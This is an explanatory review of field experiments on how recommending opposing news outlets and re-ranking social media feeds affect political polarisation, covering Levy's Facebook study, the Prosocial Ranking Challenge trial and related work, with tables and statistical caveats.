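Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, recruited Americans through Facebook advertisements in February and March 2018. The advertisements reached 978,628 people, of whom 37,494 joined the experiment. Near the end of a survey, Levy randomly offered them four liberal outlets, four conservative outlets or nothing. A platform could easily copy these offers, which consisted of ordinary Facebook "Like Page" buttons and a note explaining that subscribing could expose people to new perspectives. Levy paid nobody to subscribe, and subscribers could ignore the posts or unsubscribe later.

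The outlets were popular and had a clear slant. They included Fox News and the New York Times, which had two of the three most popular news pages on Facebook. Anyone who already subscribed to one of the outlets got a substitute, such as the Washington Post or the Daily Caller.

Among people offered opposing outlets, 48% subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of those offered outlets on their own side. This response was far better than Kurek and colleagues got from their advertisements on X, probably in part because these people had already agreed to take a survey. After adjusting for age and gender, Levy estimated that 54% of liberals accepted a conservative outlet, compared with 35% of conservatives who accepted a liberal one.

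Levy's *Online Appendix* gives the number of people who accepted each outlet. The percentages below are calculated from those counts and combine liberals and conservatives. Slant is scored from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on who shares the outlet's articles on Facebook.

| Outlet | Slant | Accepted the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 0.28 | 34% |
| Washington Times | 0.70 | 27% |
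| National Review | 0.90 | 24% |
| Fox News | 0.78 | 13% |
| New York Times | −0.55 | 33% |
| Slate | −0.68 | 26% |
| MSNBC | −0.81 | 24% |
| HuffPost | −0.62 | 22% |

Fox News, the most famous conservative outlet on the list, did worst. National Review did nearly twice as well, despite a more conservative slant and a much smaller following. The comparison somewhat understates Fox's appeal, because many of its fans already subscribed and so never got the offer. Still, Levy reports that liberals mostly avoided Fox and preferred the Wall Street Journal.

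People were more likely to subscribe to an outlet if they knew its political slant, and if they saw it as moderate. Being well known therefore seems to help a source, unless people know it as an opponent. The 2017 recommender's exclusivity ranking would push down a source like the Journal, because people on both sides share its articles.

### From subscription to reading

To see what happened after people subscribed, Levy asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded their Facebook feeds and the news sites they visited. The table covers the first two weeks for 1,648 people. The "usual" columns show the average for people who got no offer.

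| | Opposing outlets: usual | Added by the offer | Own side's outlets: usual | Added by the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts seen on Facebook | 2.8 | 31 | 22.6 | 64 |
| Visits to the outlets' websites | 1.7 | 1.3 | 13.2 | 2.7 |

Offering people opposing outlets raised visits to those outlets' websites by 79%. People didn't offset this by reading more from their own side elsewhere. Together, the liberal and conservative offers shifted the average slant of the news sites people visited by 14% of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. The shift shrank over time but was still detectable after twelve weeks.

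People also shared about twice as many posts from the opposing outlets, up from a very low base of roughly one post per ten people in two weeks. Some people added hostile comments to the posts they shared, but the number of posts shared without comment also rose.

These effects are probably larger than they would be for everyone who got the offer. Among people who kept the extension, 76% of those offered outlets subscribed to at least one, compared with 53% in the whole experiment. On the other hand, the extension did not record anything people read on their phones.

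### Warmer feelings, same opinions

About two months later, 17,635 people took a final survey that included twenty questions about issues and people in the news, such as tariffs, a ban on assault-style weapons and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. The answers of people who had been offered conservative outlets were only 0.005 standard deviations more conservative than those of people offered liberal outlets. The largest effect consistent with the data is 0.8% of the gap between liberals and conservatives, so the offers had practically no effect on issue polarisation.

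Affective polarisation did fall. Levy measured it with an index that combined the feeling thermometer with four other questions, such as how upset people would be if their child married someone from the other party. On this index, people offered opposing outlets were 0.03 standard deviations less polarised than people offered outlets on their own side. For people who subscribed, the estimated difference was 0.06 standard deviations.

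On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties was 0.58 points smaller for everyone offered opposing outlets and 0.96 points smaller for subscribers. Levy estimates that the gap in the US grew by 3.8 to 10.5 points between 1996 and 2016, so 0.58 points is equivalent to between one and three years of growth. The thermometer result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, which makes it fairly weak evidence, but the result for the whole index is stronger.

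Most of the difference seems to come from opposing outlets making people less hostile, rather than outlets from their own side making them more hostile. This is harder to establish because it requires a comparison with the control group, and 49% of that group completed the final survey, compared with 46% of the other groups. If the people who dropped out were unusual enough, the true effect could be zero. The participants were also more liberal than the country as a whole. When Levy weighted the results to match the US population, the estimate stayed the same size but was no longer statistically significant.

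Levy suggests that people came to understand why the other party holds its views without adopting them. Suppose a liberal supports a climate bill because she cares only about emissions. She also believes the bill will lower electricity prices, so she can't see an honest reason for Republicans to oppose it. Then she reads in a conservative outlet that prices will rise, and believes it. She still supports the bill, since prices were never her reason, but Republicans now seem more reasonable to her.

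Levy's model expresses this with two weighted sums:

her opinion = Σ wₖθₖ

the opinion she thinks the party should hold = Σ vₖθₖ

Here θₖ is her belief about point k, wₖ is how much she cares about it, and vₖ is how much the party cares about it. Her hostility depends on how far the party's actual position is from the second sum. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she starts with a belief of +1 on both emissions and prices. She thinks a party that cares only about prices should be at +1, but it is at −1, so the distance is 2. If her belief about prices falls to −0.5, the distance shrinks to 0.5, while her own opinion stays at +1.

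This explanation is plausible and fits some of the evidence, but it is unproven. The largest effect was on how difficult people found it to see things from each party's point of view, and their feelings towards the other party improved without cooling towards their own. But Levy found little sign that people had learned new facts, at least on the survey's eight questions, or that they now saw the other party as less extreme.

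### How the feed weakens a recommendation

A subscription doesn't guarantee that a user will see an outlet's posts, because Facebook's algorithm still decides which ones to show. Levy divided the number of posts people saw from the outlets they were offered into three parts:

posts seen = new subscriptions × share of the feed per subscription × total posts in the feed

The table gives the averages over two weeks for 1,059 people:

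| | Offered own side's outlets | Offered opposing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| New subscriptions | 2.04 | 1.54 |
| Share of the feed per subscription | 1.43% | 0.97% |
| Total posts in the feed | 2,292 | 2,043 |
| Posts seen from these outlets | 67 | 30 |

A subscription to a friendly outlet supplied nearly 50% more of the feed than one to an opposing outlet. This difference alone accounts for about 40% of the gap between 67 posts and 30. The smaller number of subscriptions accounts for 27%, less use of Facebook for 10%, and combinations of the three for the rest.

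Facebook's algorithm could have shown people fewer posts from opposing outlets without using information about their politics. An algorithm that predicts engagement will show fewer posts from an outlet if the user or similar users rarely click on them. People offered friendly outlets saw 106% more posts from them than the other group saw from opposing outlets in the first week, and about 140% more in the second. This increase suggests that the algorithm was responding to people's behaviour, although the difference was already large at the start.

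Weak evidence suggests that people offered opposing outlets also used Facebook less. If so, platforms have a commercial reason to show users less news from the other side.

This is a serious problem for a one-off recommendation. If our left-leaning user accepts a suggestion to follow the Wall Street Journal, she will probably see fewer of its posts than she would from a liberal newspaper, and fewer still if she scrolls past the first ones. A recommender that places articles directly in her feed avoids this, but it would have to do so repeatedly, because a single article is far less exposure than people received in Levy's experiment. They saw about 30 extra posts in the first two weeks, and the thermometer gap narrowed by roughly half a point.

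Changing the ranking alone would not be enough, since it can't promote opposing outlets to people who subscribe only to outlets on their own side. A platform would need to encourage people to subscribe to opposing outlets and then show them the posts.

Levy estimated that a feed with equal amounts of news from both sides would narrow the thermometer gap by 3.94 points. A more realistic feed, matching the mix of news that people read outside Facebook, would narrow it by only 0.24 to 0.62 points. Both estimates are rough, and neither accounts for users moving to another platform. A later experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, is a further reason to doubt the 3.94-point estimate.

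### Home pages, partisan sites and cable television

Researchers have also changed the news people see outside their social media feeds. Guess, Barberá, Munzert and colleagues (2021), in *The consequences of online partisan media*, ran an experiment with 1,037 Americans during the 2018 midterm election campaign. According to the University of Illinois' *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions* (2021), they asked a third of participants to make Fox News their browser's home page for a month, another third to do the same with HuffPost, and left the rest alone. They also encouraged the first two groups to follow their assigned outlet on social media.

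Records of about 19 million web visits showed that people's news habits changed for at least eight weeks. The experiment did not make people more polarised, but it reduced their trust in the mainstream press. Levy's main outcomes did not include trust in the press, so a platform that copied Levy's offers could miss a similar loss of trust.

The researchers chose each person's outlet at random, so many people would have received one from their own side, and the experiment only partly tested the effect of opposing news. In Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021), Guess suggested that platforms could use similar defaults to promote authoritative, nonpartisan sources, which would avoid having to choose between the two sides' favourite outlets.

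Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, tried to create conditions likely to cause backfire. Over twelve days, they had 639 people read six political articles from the other side's most extreme sites. Liberals read Breitbart, The American Spectator and The Blaze, while conservatives read Mother Jones, Democracy Now and The Nation. For each article, participants had to submit the link and write a short reaction. Another 319 people were the control group.

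The researchers had predicted that reading these sites would make people more hostile to the other side, and would make those with strong political identities more extreme in their opinions, but neither happened. People's views on the economy, climate change, gun control, immigration and Donald Trump became no more extreme, and they felt no worse about the other party's supporters. Hostility towards people with different views on some issues rose slightly, but the rise was no longer statistically significant once Casas and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run. Reading the sites had no detectable effect on people's well-being or their trust in institutions.

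This is evidence against the repulsion models, in which the most distant sources should do the most harm. But six articles may be too few to harden anyone's views. The articles also didn't make people friendlier to the other side.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested much more exposure to opposing news. In 2020 they paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week over a month, according to News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022). They also paid viewers to take news quizzes to check that they were paying attention. CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) puts the sample at roughly 800 people, with more than 300 in the group that switched. Participants reported watching an average of 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% were Republicans.

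In this experiment, some opinions moved towards the other side. CJR reports that the viewers who switched became more supportive of voting by mail and more negative about Trump and other Republican politicians. They were also less likely to think that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. Their party identification and their views on race, climate change and policing didn't change.

Broockman and Kalla attribute the result partly to what they call partisan coverage filtering. Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, explains that a network reports or omits information depending on whether it helps the network's side. Someone who changes channel therefore hears about different events, as well as different opinions about the same events. An opposing news outlet can thus inform people in a way that a politician's attacks on the other party may not.

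*Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, Journal of Politics, 2025) is the most encouraging of these experiments, but also the least like a recommender. It paid viewers up to $105 a week, which no platform could afford, and few Fox viewers would watch seven hours of CNN without being paid. The experiment also didn't test how regular CNN viewers would respond to Fox.

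Levy's participants felt warmer towards the other party, whereas the Fox viewers became more critical of their own side's politicians. Both changes can narrow the thermometer gap, but a designer who wants people to respect their opponents should prefer the first.

### Why might outlets do better than politicians?

The researchers behind these experiments varied whether people saw the other side's sources, or which side's sources they saw. None of them randomly assigned some people to outlets and others to politicians. The contrast between the two depends on comparing separate studies, which differ in several other respects:

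| Experiment | Opposing sources | Paid or required to read? | Amount | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Politicians, commentators, media and advocacy groups | Yes | 24 messages a day for a month | Republicans moved away; no clear change among Democrats |
| Levy | Popular news outlets | No | About 31 extra posts in two weeks | None detected |
| Casas and colleagues | Extreme news sites | Yes | Six articles in twelve days | None detected |
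| Broockman and Kalla | CNN | Yes | Up to seven hours a week for a month | Some moved towards CNN's side |

Differences in the outcomes measured explain part of the contrast between the two studies. Levy's encouraging result was about feelings, and Bail and colleagues reported no comparable result. But both studies measured political opinions, and Levy found no sign of backfire, even among conservatives offered liberal outlets. Bail and colleagues asked about general principles while Levy asked about current news, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole contrast.

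Levy thinks the user's choice may be important. A conservative who can't stand MSNBC could decline to follow it or scroll past its posts, whereas Bail and colleagues paid people to keep following the bot and asked them to turn off Twitter's ranking algorithm so that they would see its messages. The people most likely to react badly therefore had a reason to keep reading. However, Casas and colleagues and Broockman and Kalla also paid or required people to read or watch the other side, and neither study found the same backfire, so pressure alone is apparently not enough to cause it.

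Choice is the only explanation that researchers have tested by varying it directly, and they did so in a survey rather than on a social media platform. *Political and affective polarisation in a democracy in crisis* describes a Spanish experiment that assigned some people to an outlet and let others choose from the same list. Everyone who saw news read a single article on immigration. The article didn't always match the outlet's usual line, which helps separate the effect of an outlet's name from that of its content. But the experiment didn't include politicians, so it can't explain why they did worse.

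People might tolerate opposing views in small amounts but find them irritating in large ones. Bail and colleagues' bots posted 336 messages over two weeks, about ten times the number of extra posts Levy recorded. The Fox viewers are a counterexample, since they watched hours of CNN and moved towards it, although television news is very different from a stream of short political messages.

Levy also suggests that opposing opinion leaders upset people more than opposing news outlets do. This fits Bail's interview with Patty, who noticed the combative politicians and overlooked the milder columnists. No experiment here varied how hostile a source's tone was while keeping its politics the same. But the results from the extreme sites suggest that strong partisanship isn't enough to cause backfire, at least in six articles.

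Much of what news outlets publish doesn't attack anyone. In Levy's experiment, 41% of the posts that conservatives shared from the liberal outlets they had been offered contained political terms, compared with 68% of the posts that liberals shared from such outlets. Some conservatives shared HuffPost articles about parenting. Other people shared pieces by moderate columnists, or news on which both parties agreed. Politicians offer readers from the other side less material of this kind, and Rathje and colleagues' data suggest that mentioning the other side also increases shares more for politicians than for news outlets.

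Nobody has tested this by changing the proportion of attacks people see. But Levy's subscribers received a mixture of an outlet's posts, whereas a system that recommends only the most shared political articles could show people a similar proportion of attacks from a newspaper as from a politician.

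## Experiments that re-ranked whole feeds

Levy's participants agreed to follow opposing outlets, but Facebook's algorithm then showed them relatively few of the posts. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the feed itself. In a trial with 9,386 people, five alternative feeds slightly reduced affective polarisation on average, and a feed that added news from reliable outlets across the spectrum did about as well as any. An earlier trial that cut posts from users' own side on Facebook had no measurable effect on attitudes. The content of the new posts may therefore matter more than their political side, although no trial has varied the two separately.

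### Five feeds on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge began as a competition in which researchers proposed feeds that might ease political division and a panel of academics judged the entries. Stray and colleagues tested three of the entries in a field trial, along with two feeds they chose themselves, which used software from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw partly funded those two.

The team recruited Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension. When a participant opened one of these sites, the extension sent roughly the first 50 posts to the team's server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page appeared. The control group's posts also went to the server but came back unchanged after the same delay, so a slower page couldn't account for any difference between the groups.

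The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Each alternative feed had about 1,300 to 1,450 participants, and the control group had about 2,700. Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the presidential election, and in the week before the January inauguration.

The whole trial lasted about six months, but no participant had used a re-ranked feed for that long by the last survey. The two Jigsaw feeds started on 6 September, but the other three started on X and Reddit only in early October and on Facebook on 21 October. People assigned one of these later feeds had therefore used it on Facebook for one or two weeks by the pre-election survey, and for about twelve weeks by the January survey.

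### News from outlets that experts rate highly

The Add News feed is the modern system most similar to the 2017 recommender, because it also shows people articles from sources considered authoritative. The 2017 recommender found these sources by counting retweets, whereas Add News used expert ratings from NewsGuard and Ad Fontes to choose its 95 outlets. Another difference is that Add News gave each side's outlets a quarter of the weight, regardless of the user's politics.

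To match news to a user's interests, the server randomly picked 50 posts that the platform had recently shown that user. For each one, it found the five news posts closest in meaning and gave each of them a point. It then added the 50 news posts with the most points to the queue for the user's feed. Added news could make up at most 15% of the posts a user saw in a day.

If matching posts to users did not change the political balance, the opposing side's outlets would supply at most 15% × 25% = 3.75% of a feed. Many people may have seen less, because the team did not try to preserve that balance. Our left-leaning user's feed probably resembles what left-leaning outlets publish, so the matching could have sent her mostly their posts. The trial is therefore better evidence about reliable news in general than about news from the other side.

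### Small changes in feeling

The table gives each feed's effect in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Negative numbers mean less polarisation in the second column and worse experiences in the last.

| Feed | Affective polarisation | 95% range | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.077 to −0.011 | −0.068 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.075 to −0.009 | −0.016 |
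| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.057 to +0.017 | −0.064 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.052 to +0.022 | −0.025 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.046 to +0.024 | −0.010 |
| All five together | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 | −0.038 |

The polarisation index combined the feeling thermometer with a question about how comfortable people were with having friends from each party. The thermometer gap fell by 1.5 points from an average of about 40. This result is less certain than the one for the whole index, because its range runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 0.1.

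About half of the improvement may have come from people cooling towards their own party. Warmth towards the other side rose by 0.025 standard deviations and towards one's own side fell by 0.028, though neither change was statistically significant. Levy's participants, by contrast, warmed to the other party without cooling towards their own. A feed could improve this index as much by making people tired of both parties as by making them fonder of their opponents.

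The team measured user experience by asking people, for example, whether they had recently had a meaningful connection with someone on each platform or seen something there that was bad for the world. Add News worsened these answers more than it reduced polarisation, and the statistical evidence is stronger for the worsening than for the reduction. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may be "kind of a downer".

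Add News was also the only feed whose main purpose was to inform people, but participants who saw the extra news did no better than the control group at judging whether five recent headlines were true or false. The estimated effect was −0.089 standard deviations, with a range from −0.22 to +0.04. Five headlines are a crude test, and the news posts people saw may not have covered those events.

### The other four feeds

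The two Jigsaw feeds paid no attention to which side a post came from and judged only how its author had written it. Uprank Bridging used classifiers that score text for six qualities, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and put the posts with the highest average first. The other feed also took off points for manipulation and abuse:

score = B − ½M − ½T

B is the average for the six good qualities. M covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined measure of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. T covers toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. In an invented example, a well-argued but furious post scores 0.7 for B, 0.8 for M and 0.6 for T, while a plainer, calmer one scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Uprank Bridging would put the furious post first. The second feed would put the calm post first, giving it 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.4 and the furious one 0.7 − 0.4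 − 0.3 = 0.

Only the feed with the penalties clearly reduced polarisation. It did so about as much as Add News, without adding any sources and with little sign of making the platforms less pleasant. This casts some doubt on the view that reducing polarisation requires more contact with the other side. However, chance could explain the difference between the two Jigsaw feeds' results, so the trial doesn't prove that the penalties caused the reduction.

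Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the posts in each feed with ones meant to surprise partisans, but had no clear effect on polarisation. Participants on X clicked, liked and shared more, by about 0.76 actions a day over an average of about two. The feed would therefore have counted as a success under engagement-based ranking, but these participants reported worse experiences.

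Diverse Approval is the feed most like the bridging systems described earlier, and it had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. It was also the only feed that reduced time on X, by about half a minute a day from an average of three minutes. But the trial was a poor test of bridging. For the first two weeks, the feed didn't work for people who reached X through its old address, twitter.com, and the team changed the selection rules several times, including ten days before the election. The feed also relied on a language model's predictions instead of ratings from real people, as Community Notes does.

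The trial also cannot show that Add News beat Diverse Approval. The difference between them is 0.033 standard deviations, and a rough calculation puts its standard error at 0.02. Prosocial Ranking Challenge acknowledges that the team had too few participants to detect differences between the feeds.

### How firm is the result?

Before the trial, Stray and colleagues planned to combine the results from all five feeds. This gave them enough people to detect a small effect, but the combined result tests only in general whether feeds designed by informed researchers tend to reduce polarisation. A platform deciding whether to adopt Add News needs the result for that feed, which comes from a much smaller group.

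If the feeds did nothing, an overall difference this large would turn up about once in 40 trials. But the team examined ten main outcomes, and with ten independent outcomes the chance of at least one such fluke is about one in five. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, finds it most striking that all five feeds moved polarisation in the same direction. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team compared every feed with the same control group. If that group became a little more hostile for unrelated reasons, all five feeds would appear to work.

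More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, about 17,000 installed the extension, and 9,386 finished the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Only 53% of these completed a later survey, so the results on attitudes come from roughly 5,000 people. Excluding people who left in the first week probably did little to bias the comparison between groups, because everyone had an unaltered feed for at least the first 14 days and couldn't have left because of the new one. Later dropout could bias it more, but the rates were similar whichever feed people had. The comparison is therefore probably sound, but the participants were unusually willing to let researchers watch them browse, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

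The extension could not change what people saw on their phones. On desktop, participants spent an average of eight or nine minutes a day on the three sites combined, and the server usually re-ranked only the first 50 posts. Even a very good feed might have little effect in that time. This limited exposure is the best reason to expect a larger effect if a platform made the change for everyone.

The benefit may also have been concentrated among X users. Excluding everyone who had used X in the two weeks before their feed changed reduced the estimated fall in polarisation to 0.015 standard deviations, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The smaller sample could explain why the estimate became less certain, but not necessarily why it shrank.

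The main result, a fall in polarisation, was similar for Democrats (0.026 standard deviations) and everyone else (0.032). News knowledge didn't change on average, but it fell by 0.147 standard deviations among people who weren't Democrats and rose slightly, perhaps by chance, among those who were. The team tested many subgroups, so this difference could be due to chance, and the figures combine all five feeds. A platform that copied any of these feeds should still check whether Republicans end up less well informed.

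### Did platforms lose any engagement?

The title of Stray and colleagues' paper claims less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". They report that, across all five feeds, people spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Stafford points out that engagement therefore fell on two of the three platforms, and speculates that it rose on X because the platform had become so infuriating that a calmer feed was a relief.

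The gain on X is probably overstated. The simple average of the five separate estimates is only 0.13 minutes, because Diverse Approval cut time on X so sharply. On all three platforms, the reported overall figures almost exactly match those for the two Jigsaw feeds. This is probably because those feeds started a month before the others and the team's statistical model compared people by start date, which would have given the later feeds little influence on the result.

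With Add News, total time on the three sites fell by 0.03 minutes a day, with a range from a loss of 0.36 to a gain of 0.30. A platform would have little commercial reason to reject Add News on that evidence, though some users might eventually leave because their experience was worse.

### Less from one's own side

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an earlier, blunter experiment that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 election. For three months, they ranked everything from friends, Pages and groups that shared a participant's politics lower in that person's Facebook feed. The control group kept their ordinary feeds, and participants were not told whether they were in the treatment or control group.

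| Source of posts | Ordinary feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Own side | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

None of the eight main measures of attitudes clearly changed, including affective polarisation and how extreme people's opinions were. The researchers could confidently rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. They had enough participants to detect a much smaller change in affective polarisation, about 0.02, so a lack of data doesn't adequately explain the null result. An effect of 0.01 would be compatible with both this trial and the range for Stray and colleagues' five feeds.

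The altered feed added fewer political posts from the other side than the percentages suggest. Participants saw about 255 posts a day, including roughly 16 more from the other side than the control group saw. Political posts make up about 7% of what a typical American sees on Facebook, so perhaps one of those 16 was political. The rest might have been personal posts, such as a relative's holiday photographs. Participants also responded to posts from the other side at a lower rate than the control group did, and to posts from their own side at a higher rate.

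This is strong evidence against the simplest filter bubble remedy, in which a platform shows less content from one side and lets the other side fill some of the space. It is weaker evidence against recommending selected sources, because nobody chose the additional posts for quality, tone or authority, and some of the extra space went to sources with no clear politics. Prosocial Ranking Challenge explains the different results in a similar way, distinguishing between showing more content from the other side and showing more *bridging* content from it.

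### Fewer hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the tone of the feed without changing its political balance. Their experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans on X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

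For one group, the researchers pushed all these posts far down the feed for a week. Participants ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (range 0.2 to 4.1). Another group saw about 11 extra hostile posts a day, chosen to fit their own politics, and ended up 2.5 degrees colder. While people were scrolling, anger and sadness fell in the first group and rose in the second, but the researchers found no such difference in the survey afterwards. Three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few can have been giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

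The hostile posts that made people colder toward their political opponents came from their own side. A liberal can evidently come to dislike conservatives more by reading angry liberals, without seeing any conservative posts. Adding a good conservative columnist to her feed does not remove the angry liberal posts. The experiment did not separately test hostile posts from the other side, which a recommender for popular opposing sources risks adding.

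Stray and colleagues compare these 2.1 degrees with their own 1.5 and suggest that the result may be starting to replicate. But Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 is a change in the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other, part of which may come from cooling towards one's own. Exposure also differed greatly. Piccardi and colleagues' participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, compared with about three minutes on desktop in the longer trial.

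### Accounts that people keep following

An algorithm can also change a feed indirectly, by changing whom people follow. Gauthier and colleagues studied this in an experiment on X in which some participants switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and others did the reverse. The researchers then looked up which accounts 2,387 of the participants followed.

People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative political activists. Conservative accounts would have supplied 60% more of the posts in these people's chronological feeds, which show only accounts the user follows, than in those of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off followed as many activists as people who kept it on.

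The most natural explanation is that users find accounts through the algorithm and then keep following them. This would help explain why experiments that switch an algorithm off tend to find no political effects. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possibility: people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't capture, and may react differently to the same posts.

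The result is a reason for recommenders to suggest accounts as well as articles. If a left-leaning user follows a thoughtful conservative, she may keep seeing that person's posts long after the recommender is gone, whereas a re-ranked feed reverts as soon as she removes the extension. But the effects of a bad suggestion would last just as long. A cautious platform could first place a source's posts in the feed, see how users from the other side respond, and only then suggest following the account.

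The experiment is much less informative about whether people will accept opposing accounts. Attitudes changed mainly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats, so the new accounts were probably politically agreeable to many of the people who followed them. An opposing account could also appear less often in an algorithmic feed even if nobody unfollowed it, as opposing outlets did in Levy's experiment.

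Selecting posts by popularity can favour activists over news organisations, as X's algorithm did. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Activists' posts were 27% more common in the algorithmic feed, and news organisations' posts were 58% less common. A recommender that chose each side's most popular accounts on such a platform would tend to choose the activists the algorithm had already promoted. Add News avoided this by starting from a list of newsrooms.

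The algorithm changed policy opinions but not affective polarisation, whereas people usually hope a depolarising feed will do nearly the opposite. Stray and colleagues did not include policy opinions among their main outcomes, so we can't tell from their trial whether Add News also changed them.

### Monitoring polarisation on a live platform

In 2021, before running the trial, Stray warned that nobody had tested at scale whether diversifying feeds worked, and that it might fail on real platforms or make polarisation worse. Stray recommended combining diversity with a measure of civility. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, Stray said that a platform should show people "the best that the other side has to offer" and that existing abuse-detection software could help find it.

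The later Facebook experiment tested greater diversity on a large scale and found neither the hoped-for benefit nor the feared harm. Results from the feed that penalised abuse support the emphasis on civility. None of the feeds did quite what Stray had described, which was to pick civil arguments from the user's opposing side. Challenging Stereotypes came closest, but it chose posts more for being surprising than for arguing well.

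Stray also proposed that platforms continuously monitor polarisation, for example with the feeling thermometer, and use the results to judge new features. They might even need to make lower polarisation one of the algorithm's goals, so that it doesn't create conflict as a side effect of optimising for engagement. Local monitoring would matter because the same change can have opposite effects in different places. Stray told Hendrix about two experiments that paid or asked people to stay off Facebook. Staying off slightly reduced polarisation in the United States but increased it in Bosnia and Herzegovina, because people's offline friends there were less diverse than their online ones.

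The trial shows how hard such monitoring is for outsiders. Researchers would need about 21,500 people in each of two groups to reliably detect an effect of 0.027 standard deviations with a single survey. Stray and colleagues reduced this number by surveying the same people repeatedly, but still spent over $400,000 on recruitment. They also placed a short survey question in people's feeds each week, but it drew only 2,721 answers about the other party and revealed no effect. A large platform could collect that many answers in a day, so whether a company does this monitoring depends mainly on its willingness.

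Some members of the team have since started GreenEarth, a project to build open-source recommenders that users of Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, could choose for themselves. This would answer the objection about consent. It would also attract people who already want a calmer feed, so it would be a poor test of how the same feed would affect everyone else.

### A lasting effect or a small one that fades?

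An effect of 1.5 points is small by the standards of depolarisation research. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, combined the results of 77 varied treatments from 25 studies. On average, the treatments reduced hostility between partisans by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, but the benefit faded within two weeks. The researchers then ran two large experiments to test whether giving people several treatments at once, or repeating them, would work better. They found no evidence that either made the effect substantially larger or longer-lasting.

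Stray and colleagues reply that a single exposure to a feed doesn't need to have a lasting effect, because the feed can treat people every day. Prosocial Ranking Challenge calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". "Permanent" is reasonable if it means that the benefit continues for as long as the feed does. Compounding has much weaker support, and the failure of the booster shots is evidence against it.

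Daily exposure can sustain an effect without increasing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day's feed narrows the thermometer gap by 0.15 points and that a tenth of the accumulated benefit fades every day. The benefit reaches about 0.8 points after a week and eventually levels off at 1.5, where the daily gain equals the daily loss.

The benefit could grow if a platform adopted the feed for everyone. Less hostile users might post less hostile material, and politicians and journalists might change their style to suit the new ranking. *Why Depolarization is Hard* concludes that lasting change will probably require changing these incentives. The trial couldn't test this because only a few thousand people used the browser extension, too few to give politicians a reason to change their style. With wider adoption, writers might also learn to imitate the qualities that the classifiers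 reward without becoming fairer to their opponents.

Conversation may reduce polarisation more than any feed. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, treatments built on genuine dialogue remain the most effective but are hard to scale. A feed reaches all its users cheaply but changes each of them very little. Whether that small change lasts is still unknown, because Stray and colleagues ran their last survey in January 2025 and began removing the extension in February.
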